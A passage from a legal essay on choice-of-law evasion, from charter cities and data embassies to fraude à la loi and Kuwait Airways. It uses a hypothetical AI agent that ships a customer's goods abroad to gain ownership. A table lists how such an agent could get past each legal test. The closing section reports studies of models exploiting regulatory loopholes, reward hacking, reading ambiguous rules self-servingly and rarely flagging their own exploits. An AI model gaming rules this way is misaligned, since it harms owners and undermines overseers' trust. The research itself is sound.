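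Castro's government took Honduras out of ICSID in August 2024, but this did not stop the case. Her conservative successor, Nasry Asfura, brought the country back in on 16 August 2026. Rejoining has not restored the zones. On 15 September the zone's chief official, Jorge Colindres, swore in a "civil prosecutor" with powers over tax collection and public order. Six days later the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint accusing both men of treason and usurping public functions.

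Honduras Próspera, which is not a party to that complaint, responded by proposing talks, first to establish which rules now apply to its investment and then to seek a settlement. The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, says he is open to hearing its terms but must enforce the ruling. Two years after the ruling, businesses in the zone were still operating without the legal regime that had attracted them. At the end of October, Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026) reported a renewed push for such zones and protests against it.

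### Data embassies

A data embassy separates law from territory on a smaller scale. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025) defines it as a data centre in one country subject to another country's law instead of local law.

Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to set up the first data embassy there, so that copies of its essential government records, including its land register, would survive an attack at home. The treaty protects the copies mainly through immunity, which bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the server room without permission or seizing the equipment. Estonian law still governs the ownership of a farm in Estonia because the land is there, even though a copy of the land register is stored abroad. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

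Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation on 14 April 2025, would go well beyond backing up government records. It provides for three kinds of hub:

- A private hub, which a foreign government runs for its own use under a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub, which a private operator runs under an agreement with the Saudi authorities and an arrangement with a foreign government.
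- A virtual hub, which an approved company offers to its customers under the law of a designated foreign state.

The designated state's courts would have jurisdiction over what customers keep in a virtual hub, and Saudi courts could assist them. The consultation closed in May 2025, and Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January that the law had not been enacted. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is promoting a similar plan.

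The virtual hub matters most for an agent that can choose where to keep data. A hub can be a separate part of a larger data centre, so two neighbouring rooms could be under the laws of different countries. If a designer tied the law governing digital property to the location of a server, the agent could change which law applies by moving files to the next room.

### Experiment, consent and exit

Supporters of zones argue that a country can try a legal reform in one place and copy it if it works. For example, in December 1987 Shenzhen, one of China's first special economic zones, auctioned the right to use a piece of land, although the constitution still banned transfers of land. Four months later, China amended the constitution to allow such rights to be transferred. National reform might have taken much longer without the trial.

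Consent is another argument for zones. A company that opens an office in the DIFC has accepted the centre's rules and can leave if they turn out badly. The threat of departure gives the people who run a zone a reason to keep its courts honest. That threat gives less protection to anyone who has bought land there, because they can't take the land with them.

Neither consent nor exit protects people outside the zone. Residents of Crawfish Rock, who could not avoid living next to Próspera, protested in 2020 that nobody had properly consulted them. Hondurans who never visited Roatán may have to pay for the arbitration, and the 50-year guarantee would have limited what they could vote for until the 2060s or later. Honduras Próspera replies that a state should keep its promises to investors who relied on them. This is a fair point, but it is weaker when voters had little say in the promise.

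A zone might adopt a rule that does more harm than good if the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a zone lets warehouses keep any crate whose owner misses a deadline, and the agent gains 50 crates this way. Each is worth 100 to the agent and 120 to its owner. The agent gains 5,000 and pays the zone 1,000 in fees, which leaves it 4,000 better off. The owners lose 6,000, which is 1,000 more than the agent and the zone gain together. If the owners all live elsewhere, no voter in the zone has a reason to object.

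Weak oversight makes such rules more likely. Romer left the Honduran project in 2012 after the government made a deal with a developer without informing the transparency commission he was supposed to lead. The DIFC's legislators do not face elections either, but its customers include both banks that lend and companies that borrow, and a rule that favoured one group would drive away the other.

### Owners who never entered

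Under the usual lex situs rule, a zone's law has the same effect as any other local law if the host state has validly authorised it. If the agent brings Ann's crate into a zone and sells it there, the zone's law determines whether the buyer becomes the owner. The rule exists mainly to give buyers certainty, and that reason applies in a zone too.

The argument from reciprocity is much weaker for such zones. An English owner who loses goods under Norwegian law also benefits when English law protects an English buyer of Norwegian goods, because ordinary people in both countries are sometimes owners and sometimes buyers. A zone full of warehouse companies has almost no owners to protect, so its lawmakers can favour warehouses without exposing their own property to the same risk.

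A zone's recognition of a title should count for Ann if she agreed to the zone's law or brought her crate there herself. If somebody else brought the crate, a useful check is whether the host country applies the same rule in its capital, where it would affect voters who own things as well as businesses that store them. This check would block some beneficial experiments, but a zone could still try its new rule on people who chose to enter.

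An innocent buyer who relied on the zone's rule would have reason to object to this approach. But a court could protect the buyer's title even though the constraint forbade the agent to make the sale.

### Where choosing law becomes making it

An agent that moves to a zone and follows its published rules is choosing law. It is making law if the rule it relies on exists because of its own efforts. In the earlier notation, let Z be the zone's law as it stands and Z₀ the law it would have had without the agent's involvement. If Permitted(a, x, Z) is true but Permitted(a, x, Z₀) is false, the agent has created its own permission.

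Próspera has examples of both choosing law and making it. A clinic that selected Norway's medical regulations from the zone's list would be choosing law, because Norway did not write them for the clinic. A clinic that drafted its own regulations and got the zone to approve them would be making law. Honduras Próspera was also making law when it helped write the charter and developed the regulations, even though public officials had to approve the charter.

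Official approval matters more when the officials can refuse and have to listen to others. An agent that sends in one of hundreds of comments during a public consultation on a draft law probably won't change the result. It has much more influence if it supplies the text, appoints some of the people who vote on it, and is the main business that will benefit. If the agent tried to persuade country A's parliament to weaken owners' rights, Ann would at least have a chance to object. In a zone like this, the agent would face little more resistance than when it writes its own contract terms.

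The test can miss cases in which a zone's officials guess what an agent wants. Suppose they hope to attract AI-run warehouses and write a rule on unclaimed goods that favors such warehouses before any agent asks. Z and Z₀ are then identical, so under the test the agent has only chosen the law. Ann loses her crate just as she would if the agent had drafted the rule.

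## How courts and legislatures stop evasion by change of place

Some courts ignore a move made to escape a law. Others accept the move but refuse to apply a particular foreign rule, or apply one of their own rules regardless of which law governs. Legislatures have gone further in a few fields, either by changing the connecting factor so that a move counts only if it is genuine or early, or by removing the benefit of moving.

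### Evasion of law

French courts can disregard a change of connecting factor if someone made it only to escape the law that would otherwise apply. French lawyers call this *fraude à la loi*, evasion of law. The leading case dates from 1878, and an annotated edition of the Cour de cassation's *Princesse de Bauffremont C. Prince de Bauffremont* (2012) gives the facts. (The Cour de cassation is France's highest court for civil cases.)

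France had banned divorce in 1816. In August 1874 a Paris court granted the Princesse de Bauffremont a judicial separation, which let her live apart from her husband but not remarry. She was Belgian by birth and French by marriage. She moved temporarily to Saxe-Altenburg, a German duchy, and became a citizen there in May 1875. The duchy's law treated separated Catholics as divorced, and that October she married a Romanian prince in Berlin. Her first husband asked the French courts to annul the marriage.

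Nationality was the connecting factor for divorce, so the wife's new nationality pointed to the law of Saxe-Altenburg. The Cour de cassation still applied French law. The lower courts had found that she did not want the rights and duties of a citizen of the duchy. They found that she had become one only to escape France's ban on divorce, and that she meant to give up the nationality as soon as she had it. Her husband could therefore treat her acts as having no effect against him.

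The court could have reached the same result without discussing evasion. The lower court had already held that a wife could not change nationality without her husband's permission, so the princess was still French. That rule is long obsolete, but the court's reasoning about evasion became the foundation of the doctrine.

According to the commentary in the annotated edition, evasion requires:

- a real and lawful change to something that affects the choice of law;
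- a binding rule that would have applied without the change;
- the sole purpose of escaping that rule.

The princess's new nationality was genuine, so the court needed a reason to ignore it. If it had been a sham, resting on forged citizenship papers, the court would only have had to find out the truth and apply French law to it.

One example in the commentary closely resembles Ann's crate. A lender holds a movable object as security and expects the borrower to become insolvent. He wants to keep the object, so he takes it to a country whose law allows that. The doctrine would let a French court disregard the move.

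The rule against evasion also covers attempts to change how a court characterises an issue. In a case that ended in 1985, a father owned a building in France, where the law reserves part of a parent's estate for the children. He exchanged the building for shares in a company. The law of his last home, which reserved nothing for his children, governed who inherited the shares. The French courts disregarded the exchange and reduced a gift he had made by enough to restore the children's share, instead of cancelling it.

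### Proving a motive

The usual objection to the doctrine is that a judge cannot know why somebody moved. The commentary answers that the judge can compare all the effects the change would normally have with how the person uses it. A new nationality brings many rights and duties, and the princess wanted only the right to remarry. If she had settled in Saxe-Altenburg and lived as its other citizens did, her wish to remarry would not have made the change an evasion.

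This method works less well for goods. A crate takes on no new duties when it crosses a border, so there is little for its holder to accept or avoid. The holder may also have a second reason for the move. Suppose shipping Ann's crate to country B costs the agent 5 and saves it 2 in storage charges. The saving alone would not justify the move, but the agent can truthfully say that escaping law A was not its *sole* purpose. A sensible judge would probably ignore so small a saving, but would have a much harder decision if the saving were 6.

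Article 18 of Belgium's *Law of 16 July 2004 Holding the Code of Private International Law* (2004) puts the doctrine into statute, again with a sole purpose test. But it applies only in matters "where parties may not freely dispose of their rights", such as family status. Owners can usually sell or give away their goods, so Article 18 would probably not help Ann.

The doctrine can also hurt people who took no part in the evasion, such as children born through surrogacy abroad. In March 2014 France's highest civil court refused to give effect to a surrogacy that a French man had arranged in Mumbai, because he had gone there to avoid the French ban (Cuniberti, 2014, *French Supreme Court Denies Effect to Foreign Surrogacies*). That June the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France over its treatment of other children born this way, and in 2015 the French court stopped treating surrogacy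 alone as a reason to refuse to register such a child's birth.

### Why English courts do not ask

English law has no general doctrine of evasion. In *Simonin v Mallac* (1860) an English court upheld the marriage of a French couple who had come to London to avoid a French requirement about parental consent. English judges also accepted the marriages of English couples who eloped to Scotland to avoid a similar requirement. In 1856 Parliament dealt with the elopements by requiring one of the couple to have lived in Scotland for 21 days before the wedding, which a registrar could check without asking why they had come.

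English judges applied Italian law in *Winkworth* because they preferred certainty, and that preference also counts against a test of motive. Another reason against such a test is that some English connecting factors, such as domicile, already include intention, although the location of goods does not. To acquire a domicile in a new country, an adult has to live there and intend to stay indefinitely, so someone who moves for a quick divorce and plans to go home has not changed domicile.

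English courts do have narrower tools. In *Vita Food Products v Unus Shipping* (1939), the Privy Council said a choice of law in a contract had to be "bona fide and legal", though courts have rarely struck down a clause on that ground. In *Regazzoni v Sethia* (1957), a seller had agreed to ship Indian jute bags to Genoa, and both sides knew the buyer would send them on to South Africa, which India's export ban forbade. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to enforce the contract because doing so would have given India a just cause for complaint. That reason concerns relations between governments, so a private owner like Ann could seldom rely on it.

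### Kuwait Airways and public policy

The public policy exception lets a court refuse to apply a provision of foreign law that its choice-of-law rule selects, if the court finds the result intolerable. The leading English case on the exception in property disputes arose from a government's theft.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the Iraqi government told Iraqi Airways, which it controlled, to fly ten of Kuwait Airways' airliners to Basra, according to the Court of Appeal's November 2000 judgment in *Kuwait Airways Corporation v Iraqi Airways Company (Nos 4 & 5)*. Iraq's Resolution 369, which took effect on 17 September, dissolved Kuwait Airways and transferred "all of its moveable and immovable assets" to Iraqi Airways, according to a later High Court judgment published by The National Archives. Iraqi Airways repainted some of the aircraft in its own colours.

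Kuwait Airways sued in London in January 1991. The following month, bombing destroyed four of the aircraft at Mosul. The other six ended up in Iran, which charged Kuwait Airways $20 million for their return.

The claim depended on who owned the aircraft after 17 September. In 1995 the House of Lords had held that state immunity protected Iraqi Airways for everything it did before Resolution 369, including removing the aircraft, so Kuwait Airways could sue only over what happened afterwards. By then the aircraft were in Iraq, and under Iraqi law they belonged to Iraqi Airways.

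The court could have avoided this result by changing the choice-of-law rule. Dutta, in *Public policy und die Wirkungen des Völkerrechts im englischen Internationalen Privatrecht*, considers two ways to do this, one of which is to apply the law of the country where an aircraft is registered, as Germany does. The ten aircraft would then have stayed under Kuwaiti law, because an international convention prevents a valid registration in a second country until the first cancels its own. But Iraq was the occupying power, so a court applying Kuwaiti law might still have ended up applying Iraqi decrees.

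The other is an exception for a thief who carries goods to a second country and knowingly relies on its law to become their owner. It would stop the warehouse agent directly. Dutta rejects it, even though the thief and the state were working together in this case, because exceptions for individual cases would destroy the certainty that the lex situs rule is meant to provide. I think he overstates the harm to certainty. An exception confined to the thief need not affect a later innocent buyer, and the thief has no good claim to certainty.

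In May 2002 the House of Lords kept the lex situs rule but refused to recognise Iraq's resolution. Iraq had tried to extinguish Kuwait as a state and seize its assets, in gross breach of international law. The UN Security Council had declared the annexation void and told states not to recognise it, so an English court that gave effect to the transfer would have put Britain in breach of its own obligations.

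The judges then applied what was left of Iraqi law, under which using someone else's aircraft as one's own was a wrong called usurpation. If r is the rule that a court rejects, the constraint becomes:

Do a to x only if Permitted(a, x, s(f) without r).

The facts f and the choice-of-law rule s stay the same, so nobody has to prove why the aircraft moved.

Removing a single rule from a foreign country's law can produce a law that no court there would have applied. Lord Scott dissented partly for this reason. Crawford (2003) explains in *Kuwait Airways Corporation v Iraqi Airways Company* that he seems to have agreed with the majority about ownership. But he thought an English court deciding whether Iraqi Airways had committed a wrong in Iraq could not pretend that the resolution had never been part of Iraqi law.

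Kuwait Airways recovered no damages for the four aircraft at Mosul, because the Court of Appeal held that the bombing would have destroyed them even if Iraqi Airways had not treated them as its own.

### How close the aircraft are to Ann's crate

*Kuwait Airways* is the closest legal parallel to an agent that moves a thing to a place whose law favours the agent. In *Winkworth*, the foreign law protected an innocent buyer who had played no part in bringing the goods to Italy. Iraqi Airways itself flew the aircraft to Iraq, where the law then made it their owner without any sale to a third party. Because immunity covered the taking, the court had to consider the later use of the aircraft separately, much as a constraint would be applied to each of an agent's acts in turn.

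But Kuwait Airways won on a narrow ground, a flagrant breach of international law that the Security Council had already condemned. Dutta shows that English judges have not refused to recognise a taking of property merely because the owner was not compensated. In *Luther v Sagor* (1921) they recognised the Soviet government's seizure of a company's timber, though the company got nothing for it. The judges in *Kuwait Airways* also declined to treat Iraq's resolution as a violation of human rights, although it singled out a Kuwaiti company.

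An agent would not need anything so extreme. Suppose country B has a decades-old statute that lets warehouses keep goods after a missed deadline. It applies to everyone, and no UN body has ever mentioned it. If the agent moves Ann's crate to B, an English judge might dislike the outcome but would probably have to accept it. Belgium's code makes the exception depend partly on how closely the case is connected with Belgium, so a Belgian court would have even less reason to help an owner who lived elsewhere.

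### Overriding mandatory rules

Courts use public policy to exclude a foreign rule, whereas they apply overriding mandatory rules to every situation within those rules' scope, whatever law governs the contract. Article 9 of Rome I, the EU regulation on the law of contracts, defines overriding mandatory rules as those that a country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests, such as its political, social or economic organisation.

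The person relying on the rule has to show that the legislature meant it to apply in this way and that the facts fall within it, whatever anyone's motive was. In *Ingmar v Eaton* (2000), decided before Rome I existed, a Californian manufacturer had a British firm as its sales agent in the UK and Ireland, and their contract chose Californian law. When the relationship ended, the British firm claimed the compensation that an EU directive gives to commercial agents. The European Court of Justice held that the parties could not avoid the directive by choosing the law of a non-member country, because the firm had done its work in the EU.

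For Ann, the obvious candidate for an overriding rule is law A's requirement that a warehouse wait two months before selling a customer's goods. If A's legislature made that rule overriding, a court in A would apply it despite the choice of law B in her contract, even if she ran a gallery and so could not rely on the consumer rules. But she would have to persuade the court that the rule protects a public interest of A as well as the private interests of people who store things, and judges in some countries are strict about this.

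She also needs the right court, because under Article 9 a court can always apply its own country's overriding rules. It may give effect to another country's only if the contract has to be, or has been, performed in that country and the rules make performance unlawful. In *Nikiforidis* (2016), Greece had cut the pay of its public employees, including a teacher at a Greek state school in Nuremberg. Because he worked in Germany, the European Court held that a German court could not apply the Greek cuts as overriding rules, though it could take them into account as facts if German law allowed. If the agent moves Ann's crate to B, sells it there and gets the dispute heard there, A's waiting period may have no effect.

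Article 20 of Belgium's code is more permissive in the fields that EU regulations leave to Belgian law. It lets a judge give effect to the overriding rules of any country closely connected to the case, after considering their purpose and the consequences of applying them or not. A country's rules could therefore protect goods that have already left it, but only if a Belgian judge agreed to give them effect.

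### Centre of main interests

Under the EU's Insolvency Regulation of 2015, the main proceedings take place in the country where a company has its centre of main interests, regardless of where it is registered. This centre is where the company regularly administers its affairs, and outsiders must be able to identify it. That country's law then largely decides how creditors rank and which earlier payments a court can reverse.

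The regulation presumes that a company's centre is at its registered office, unless the company moved that office to another member state within the three months before someone asked a court to open proceedings. This rule affects only what the court presumes and does not ban companies from moving during those months. A company that moved two months ago can still prove that its centre moved too, and a creditor can show that a company registered in B for ten years is run from A.

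The businessman Seán Quinn had himself declared bankrupt in Northern Ireland in November 2011, when the earlier regulation applied. He could expect to be free of his debts there after one year, compared with twelve in the Republic of Ireland at the time. His creditor, the former Anglo Irish Bank, objected that he lived and ran his affairs in the Republic. The Belfast court agreed and annulled the bankruptcy in January 2012.

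A company can still change which insolvency law applies to it by actually relocating. In 2009 the holding company Hellas Telecommunications, registered in Luxembourg, moved its head office to London, told its creditors, opened a bank account there and held its negotiations with them there. An English judge accepted that its centre of main interests had moved, although the purpose was to use English insolvency law. The test requires real relocation, so a motive to escape another law does not defeat the move. A business run by software would have little to move, whether the test looks at its centre of main interests or its real seat.

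Article 19 of Belgium's code lets a court look at substance more generally. If a case has only a very slight connection with the country whose law would normally apply but a very close one with another country, the court applies the other country's law. This might help Ann if her crate spent one day in B while she, the agent and their contract were all in A. However, the judge must consider how predictable the result is and cannot use Article 19 if the parties validly chose the governing law.

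### The principal purpose test

Tax treaties lower the tax on payments between the countries that sign them, and companies from elsewhere often try to get these lower rates by setting up a subsidiary in a treaty country. Many treaties now deny the benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The taxpayer can keep the benefit by showing that it fits the treaty's object and purpose. More than a hundred jurisdictions have signed an OECD convention that adds this test or a similar one to existing treaties.

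Suppose country S charges 25 per cent tax on dividends paid abroad, but only 5 per cent under its treaty with R. An agent's company in T, which has no treaty with S, expects a dividend of 1,000 from S. It pays 20 to set up a subsidiary in R and receives the dividend there. The tax falls from 250 to 50, which leaves the agent 180 better off. If S denies the treaty rate under the principal purpose test, the tax goes back to 250 and the agent has wasted the 20.

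This test is much easier to meet than the one in *Bauffremont*. The tax authority does not have to prove what anybody actually thought, and the agent cannot escape by pointing to another purpose. In *Alta Energy* (2021), which concerned a treaty without the test, a Luxembourg company claimed exemption from Canadian tax on a gain of more than C$380 million. Its owners had moved the investment to Luxembourg largely for that exemption. Canada's Supreme Court allowed the exemption six to three, because Canada had agreed to it and the company met the treaty's conditions.

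The OECD's commentary is meant to protect ordinary business. In one of its examples, a manufacturer wants to build a plant abroad, finds three countries with similar conditions and chooses the only one that has a tax treaty with its home country. The manufacturer keeps the treaty's benefits because its main purpose is to expand production, even though the treaty determined where it built the plant. An agent that wanted a treaty's benefits could use this example as a guide and find a business activity substantial enough to justify them.

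### Rules that leave nothing to gain

A legislature can also choose a connecting factor that makes moving the property pointless. Belgian law, for example, lets the original owner of stolen goods choose between the law of the place where the goods were when they disappeared and the law of the place where they are when she claims them.

Suppose thieves take goods from an English house, and a collector buys them in Italy and later brings them to Belgium. The owner can choose English law and argue that the thieves had no title to pass on. Italian law is not one of the options, so the sale in Italy does not decide the case. The buyer's one defence is to rely on the protection available where the goods are now, but only if the law of the place of disappearance gives a good-faith possessor no protection at all. English law does protect innocent buyers by limiting the time for claims against them,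 so a court might decide that he does not need this defence.

Only a court that follows Belgian choice-of-law rules will apply this rule, so the collector could have avoided it by keeping the goods in Italy. The word "stolen" may also exclude Ann's crate. French and Belgian property law have traditionally distinguished theft from a breach of trust by someone who received goods lawfully, such as a warehouse. If a judge drew the same distinction here, the rule would protect Ann against burglars but not against the agent.

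Directive 2014/60/EU covers cultural objects that have unlawfully left a member state since the start of 1993. The state can ask a court in the member state where the object is now to order its return. That court does not decide who owns the object. After the return, the requesting state's law governs ownership. A national treasure smuggled from Greece and sold to an innocent buyer in Italy would go back to Greece, and Greek law would govern its ownership. The directive does not specify whether Greek law includes Greece's choice-of-law rules, which might make Italian law apply because the sale took place in Italy.

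A buyer who can prove that he took due care when he acquired the object may get compensation from the requesting state, which makes returning it less unfair. Only a state can use the directive, and only for objects that it treats as national treasures, so the directive doesn't help a private collector whose netsuke don't qualify. The state generally has three years to bring a claim after learning where the object is and who holds it, and no more than thirty years after the removal, or seventy-five for objects from some public and church collections.

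### Purpose, substance, timing and outcome

These answers differ in what a court has to examine, and so in what an agent would have to do to get past them.

| The court examines | Rules that work this way | The agent's likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evasion of law, principal purpose test | Find a second reason for the move |
| Substance | Centre of main interests, Belgium's closer-connection rule | Move enough of the business to make it real |
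| Timing | Three-month look-back, 21 days' residence in Scotland | Move earlier |
| Outcome | Public policy, overriding mandatory rules, the rules on stolen and cultural goods | Keep the thing and the dispute away from courts that apply the rule |

Tests of purpose match the wrongdoing most closely, since the same journey may be innocent or not depending on why someone made it. But they deter poorly if courts often miss the motive. If the agent spends 5 to ship Ann's crate, sells it for 100, and must pay her 120 if a court finds evasion, the agent's expected gain is 95 − 120p, where p is the chance of that finding. A purely self-interested agent would go ahead unless p were above about 79 per cent.

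Tests of substance make a move more expensive, but an agent can spread that cost over a thousand crates, just as it can spread the cost of a new registration. These tests also need a stated penalty for failure, which the genuine link requirement for ships lacked.

A short waiting period does little to stop anyone who can plan ahead. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, waiting three months for a gain of 100 reduces its present value by about 1.2. The look-back works mainly because companies close to insolvency can rarely wait three months. A solvent warehouse company that might need B's law could register there years in advance.

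Of the rules discussed here, only those about outcome can make planning useless, because the agent's reasons and preparations do not affect the result. They are also the most likely to harm an innocent person. When the English owner recovers her goods in Belgium, the collector who bought them honestly in Italy loses the goods and, unless he can find the seller, the price he paid. Legislatures have mostly accepted that result for thefts and national treasures, and left ordinary sales to the law of the place.

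## What tests show about AI systems and gaps in rules

The agent in the earlier examples looks for a favourable law without being told to, and it correctly identifies which law applies once it has moved. Researchers have tested AI systems for each ability separately, mostly outside property law.

### Training a model inside a set of rules

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Models trained this way sometimes get high scores in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) suspected that regulations would lead to the same behaviour, because regulations also set measurable targets, thresholds and exceptions while stating their purpose only in part.

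The researchers built 72 simulated settings. For 32 of them, they took real regulations that authorities had amended to close loopholes and removed the amendments. Another 20 have a planted loophole in a realistic institution, and the last 20 retell those stories in fictional worlds.

The model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the plan's actions, applies hidden rules about their consequences and calculates the score. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes it for later plans. Training runs for ten rounds of six plans each. The prompt includes an instruction to score highly but does not mention loopholes.

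Liu and colleagues then counted how many of the known loopholes the model had found. They compared the trained model with three search methods that used the same number of plans but no training.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans in one batch | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules added | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
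| Combining and altering the best earlier plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

The model in this table is Qwen3-30B, whose weights anyone can download. Four other open models found between 46 and 52 per cent of the real loopholes after the same training.

Training helped with the real regulations, but the untrained model had already found more than half of the loopholes in a single batch and did better than the trained one in the fictional worlds. The results are therefore good evidence that a model will use loopholes when asked only for a high score, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning causes this.

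The real loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have reproduced some of them from its training data. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the results in the fictional worlds, where every method still found at least half of the loopholes. Another language model matched plans to loopholes, and its judgments agreed with those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

### Where the loophole is another jurisdiction

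In one of the real settings, "BEPS Tax", the trained model found 80 per cent of the loopholes. BEPS stands for base erosion and profit shifting, the usual name for methods companies use to move taxable profits to low-tax countries. The figure covers every loophole in the setting, so it does not show how often the model proposed moving profits abroad.

The real cases also include the "Texas two-step", in which a company uses Texas law to move its liabilities into a separate entity and then puts that entity into bankruptcy. Liu and colleagues list a type of loophole in which an organisation facing several sets of rules complies with whichever suits it, as when banks route business through lax jurisdictions.

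These settings come closest to testing LoPucki's prediction that software in control of a company would move to the least demanding state. But the tax setting concerns what a company owes the government, whereas the warehouse agent in the example of Ann's crate would profit by ending a particular person's ownership. A model might be more reluctant to do that, but the tax results can't show this either way.

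### Defences that mostly failed

Adding a rule after each exploit directly tests the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five settings. In the drug patent setting, the model found 64 distinct loopholes while the system added 58 rules. Later plans often kept the same method and changed only enough to fit the new wording.

The added rules had some effect. Scores usually peaked early, and in four of the five settings none of the plans in the last round passed the checks. But the simulator amended its rules after every exploit, which a legislature cannot do with a statute.

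Multiplying the penalties by twenty delayed the model's first discovery of a loophole but barely changed how many it eventually found. This makes sense because a plan that complies with the rules incurs no penalty. Likewise, doubling the damages for theft in country A would not deter an agent that ships the crate to country B and acts lawfully there.

Changing the training method also had limited effect. The most successful change made the model's outputs less varied, which cut the average discovery rate in three settings from 70 to 57 per cent. In the BEPS setting the rate fell only from 80 to 70 per cent.

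Models often refused when a prompt told them outright to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never when it asked for a high score, even though the resulting plans also used loopholes. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. A designer who relies on the agent to flag its own evasion of the law would therefore miss most cases like these.

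All of this happened in written plans inside a simulator. The experiments did not cover the leading commercial models or agents that act through real tools. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not claim to measure real-world harm.

### Choosing the convenient reading

An agent can also exploit a rule by interpreting it differently from case to case. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested this in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* by giving models a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous instruction.

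In the first experiment, each model had instructions to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it always answered that the user wanted more than one, so it had understood the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, while most of the other models gave more. The price of the objects and the size of the stock had little effect on the models that exploited the wording.

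The second experiment used tax rules of the form "A and B or C". Suppose a client pays 30 per cent if she lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and 10 per cent otherwise. She lives in New York, is unmarried and has donated. She pays 30 per cent if the rule means "(Texas and married) or donated", but 10 per cent if it means "Texas and (married or donated)".

Choi and colleagues also ran each case with the two percentages swapped. A model that always reads the rule the same way arrives at the higher rate in one version and the lower rate in the other, for an average of 20 per cent. A lower average means the model is changing its reading to suit the client. The larger and commercial models did this consistently, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it most, though it was still far from choosing the lower rate every time.

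The tax result is ambiguous. Most of the stronger models said the government would prefer the client to pay less, so they may not have thought they were defeating anyone's purpose. A card game with the same kind of rule avoids this problem. The stronger models knew their opponent wanted them to score fewer points, and still tended to pick the reading that gave them more.

An agent bound by a property constraint could use the same tactic on characterisation, treating a dispute as one about title when that favours it and as one about contract when that does. Each classification might look reasonable by itself, so a reviewer would have to compare many of the agent's decisions to detect the tactic, as Choi and colleagues did by swapping the percentages. Their results are dated, since every model they tested came out in early 2025 or before. Several smaller models trained to reason at length also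 mostly did not exploit the loopholes.

Other researchers ask models for loopholes directly. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests whether models can check American tax strategies, fill in missing steps and devise complete strategies from scratch. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes translating legal text into a formal language that a planning program can search. Both projects aim to help governments find gaps before taxpayers do. They show what models can do on request but provide little evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

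### Ordinary compliance

An agent may also simply break the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 600 harmless requests that an agent working for an organisation in the EU could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully. The requests cover data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. A program checks the exact instructions the agent sends to its software tools against a list of lawful and unlawful options.

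The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3 per cent of runs and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 per cent. Lichkovski and colleagues report a gap of 27.4 points, but the difference between their figures is 17.2. The ranking is uncertain because even the margins of error for the best and worst models overlap. Larger models did not do reliably better, and among the Qwen models the smallest scored highest.

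Adding the text of the relevant EU law to Gemini's instructions, along with an order to comply, made almost no difference. This suggests that designers may not be able to make a property constraint work by attaching the right statute to it.

The percentages are rough estimates, because the researchers discarded every run in which a model did not use the necessary tool. In the worst-affected category, they kept only about 30 per cent of runs. The 600 requests are also variations on 60 originals, and the rewording lowered their quality. All seven models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

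Two newer projects test agents under more pressure. *ReguSim* (2026) gives agents financial rules and incentives to break them, using invented records and rules written for the experiment. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether agents overstep their permissions during multi-step tasks, and links the violations to 130 legal provisions from four jurisdictions. It groups provisions that impose similar duties, such as collecting no more personal data than necessary. Where countries agree this closely, an agent can often do the right thing without knowing whose law applies, but countries disagree about who owns stolen goods after an innocent buyer has paid for them.

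Better legal knowledge should reduce accidental violations, but it could increase choice-of-law arbitrage. An agent that confuses the laws of A and B may keep the crate in A, where doing so is unlawful. If it understood both laws, it could see the reason to ship the crate to B before keeping it.

### Matching a rule to its country

Kolt and colleagues called for tests of whether AI systems identify the right jurisdiction. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests part of that skill on 2026 models. Its 6,149 questions present the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, and whether the contract is valid depends on different conditions in each place.

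The easier questions require the model to give the result in one named jurisdiction, while the hardest require it to match each of the three jurisdictions to its own conclusion from a list.

| Model | One named jurisdiction | All three matched correctly | Citation score on the matching task (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 71.8% | 48.2 |
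| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 62.7% | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% | 24.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can have learned the rules and still attribute them to the wrong country. An agent that made this mistake with stolen goods might apply Italy's rule in England and wrongly treat a buyer as the owner.

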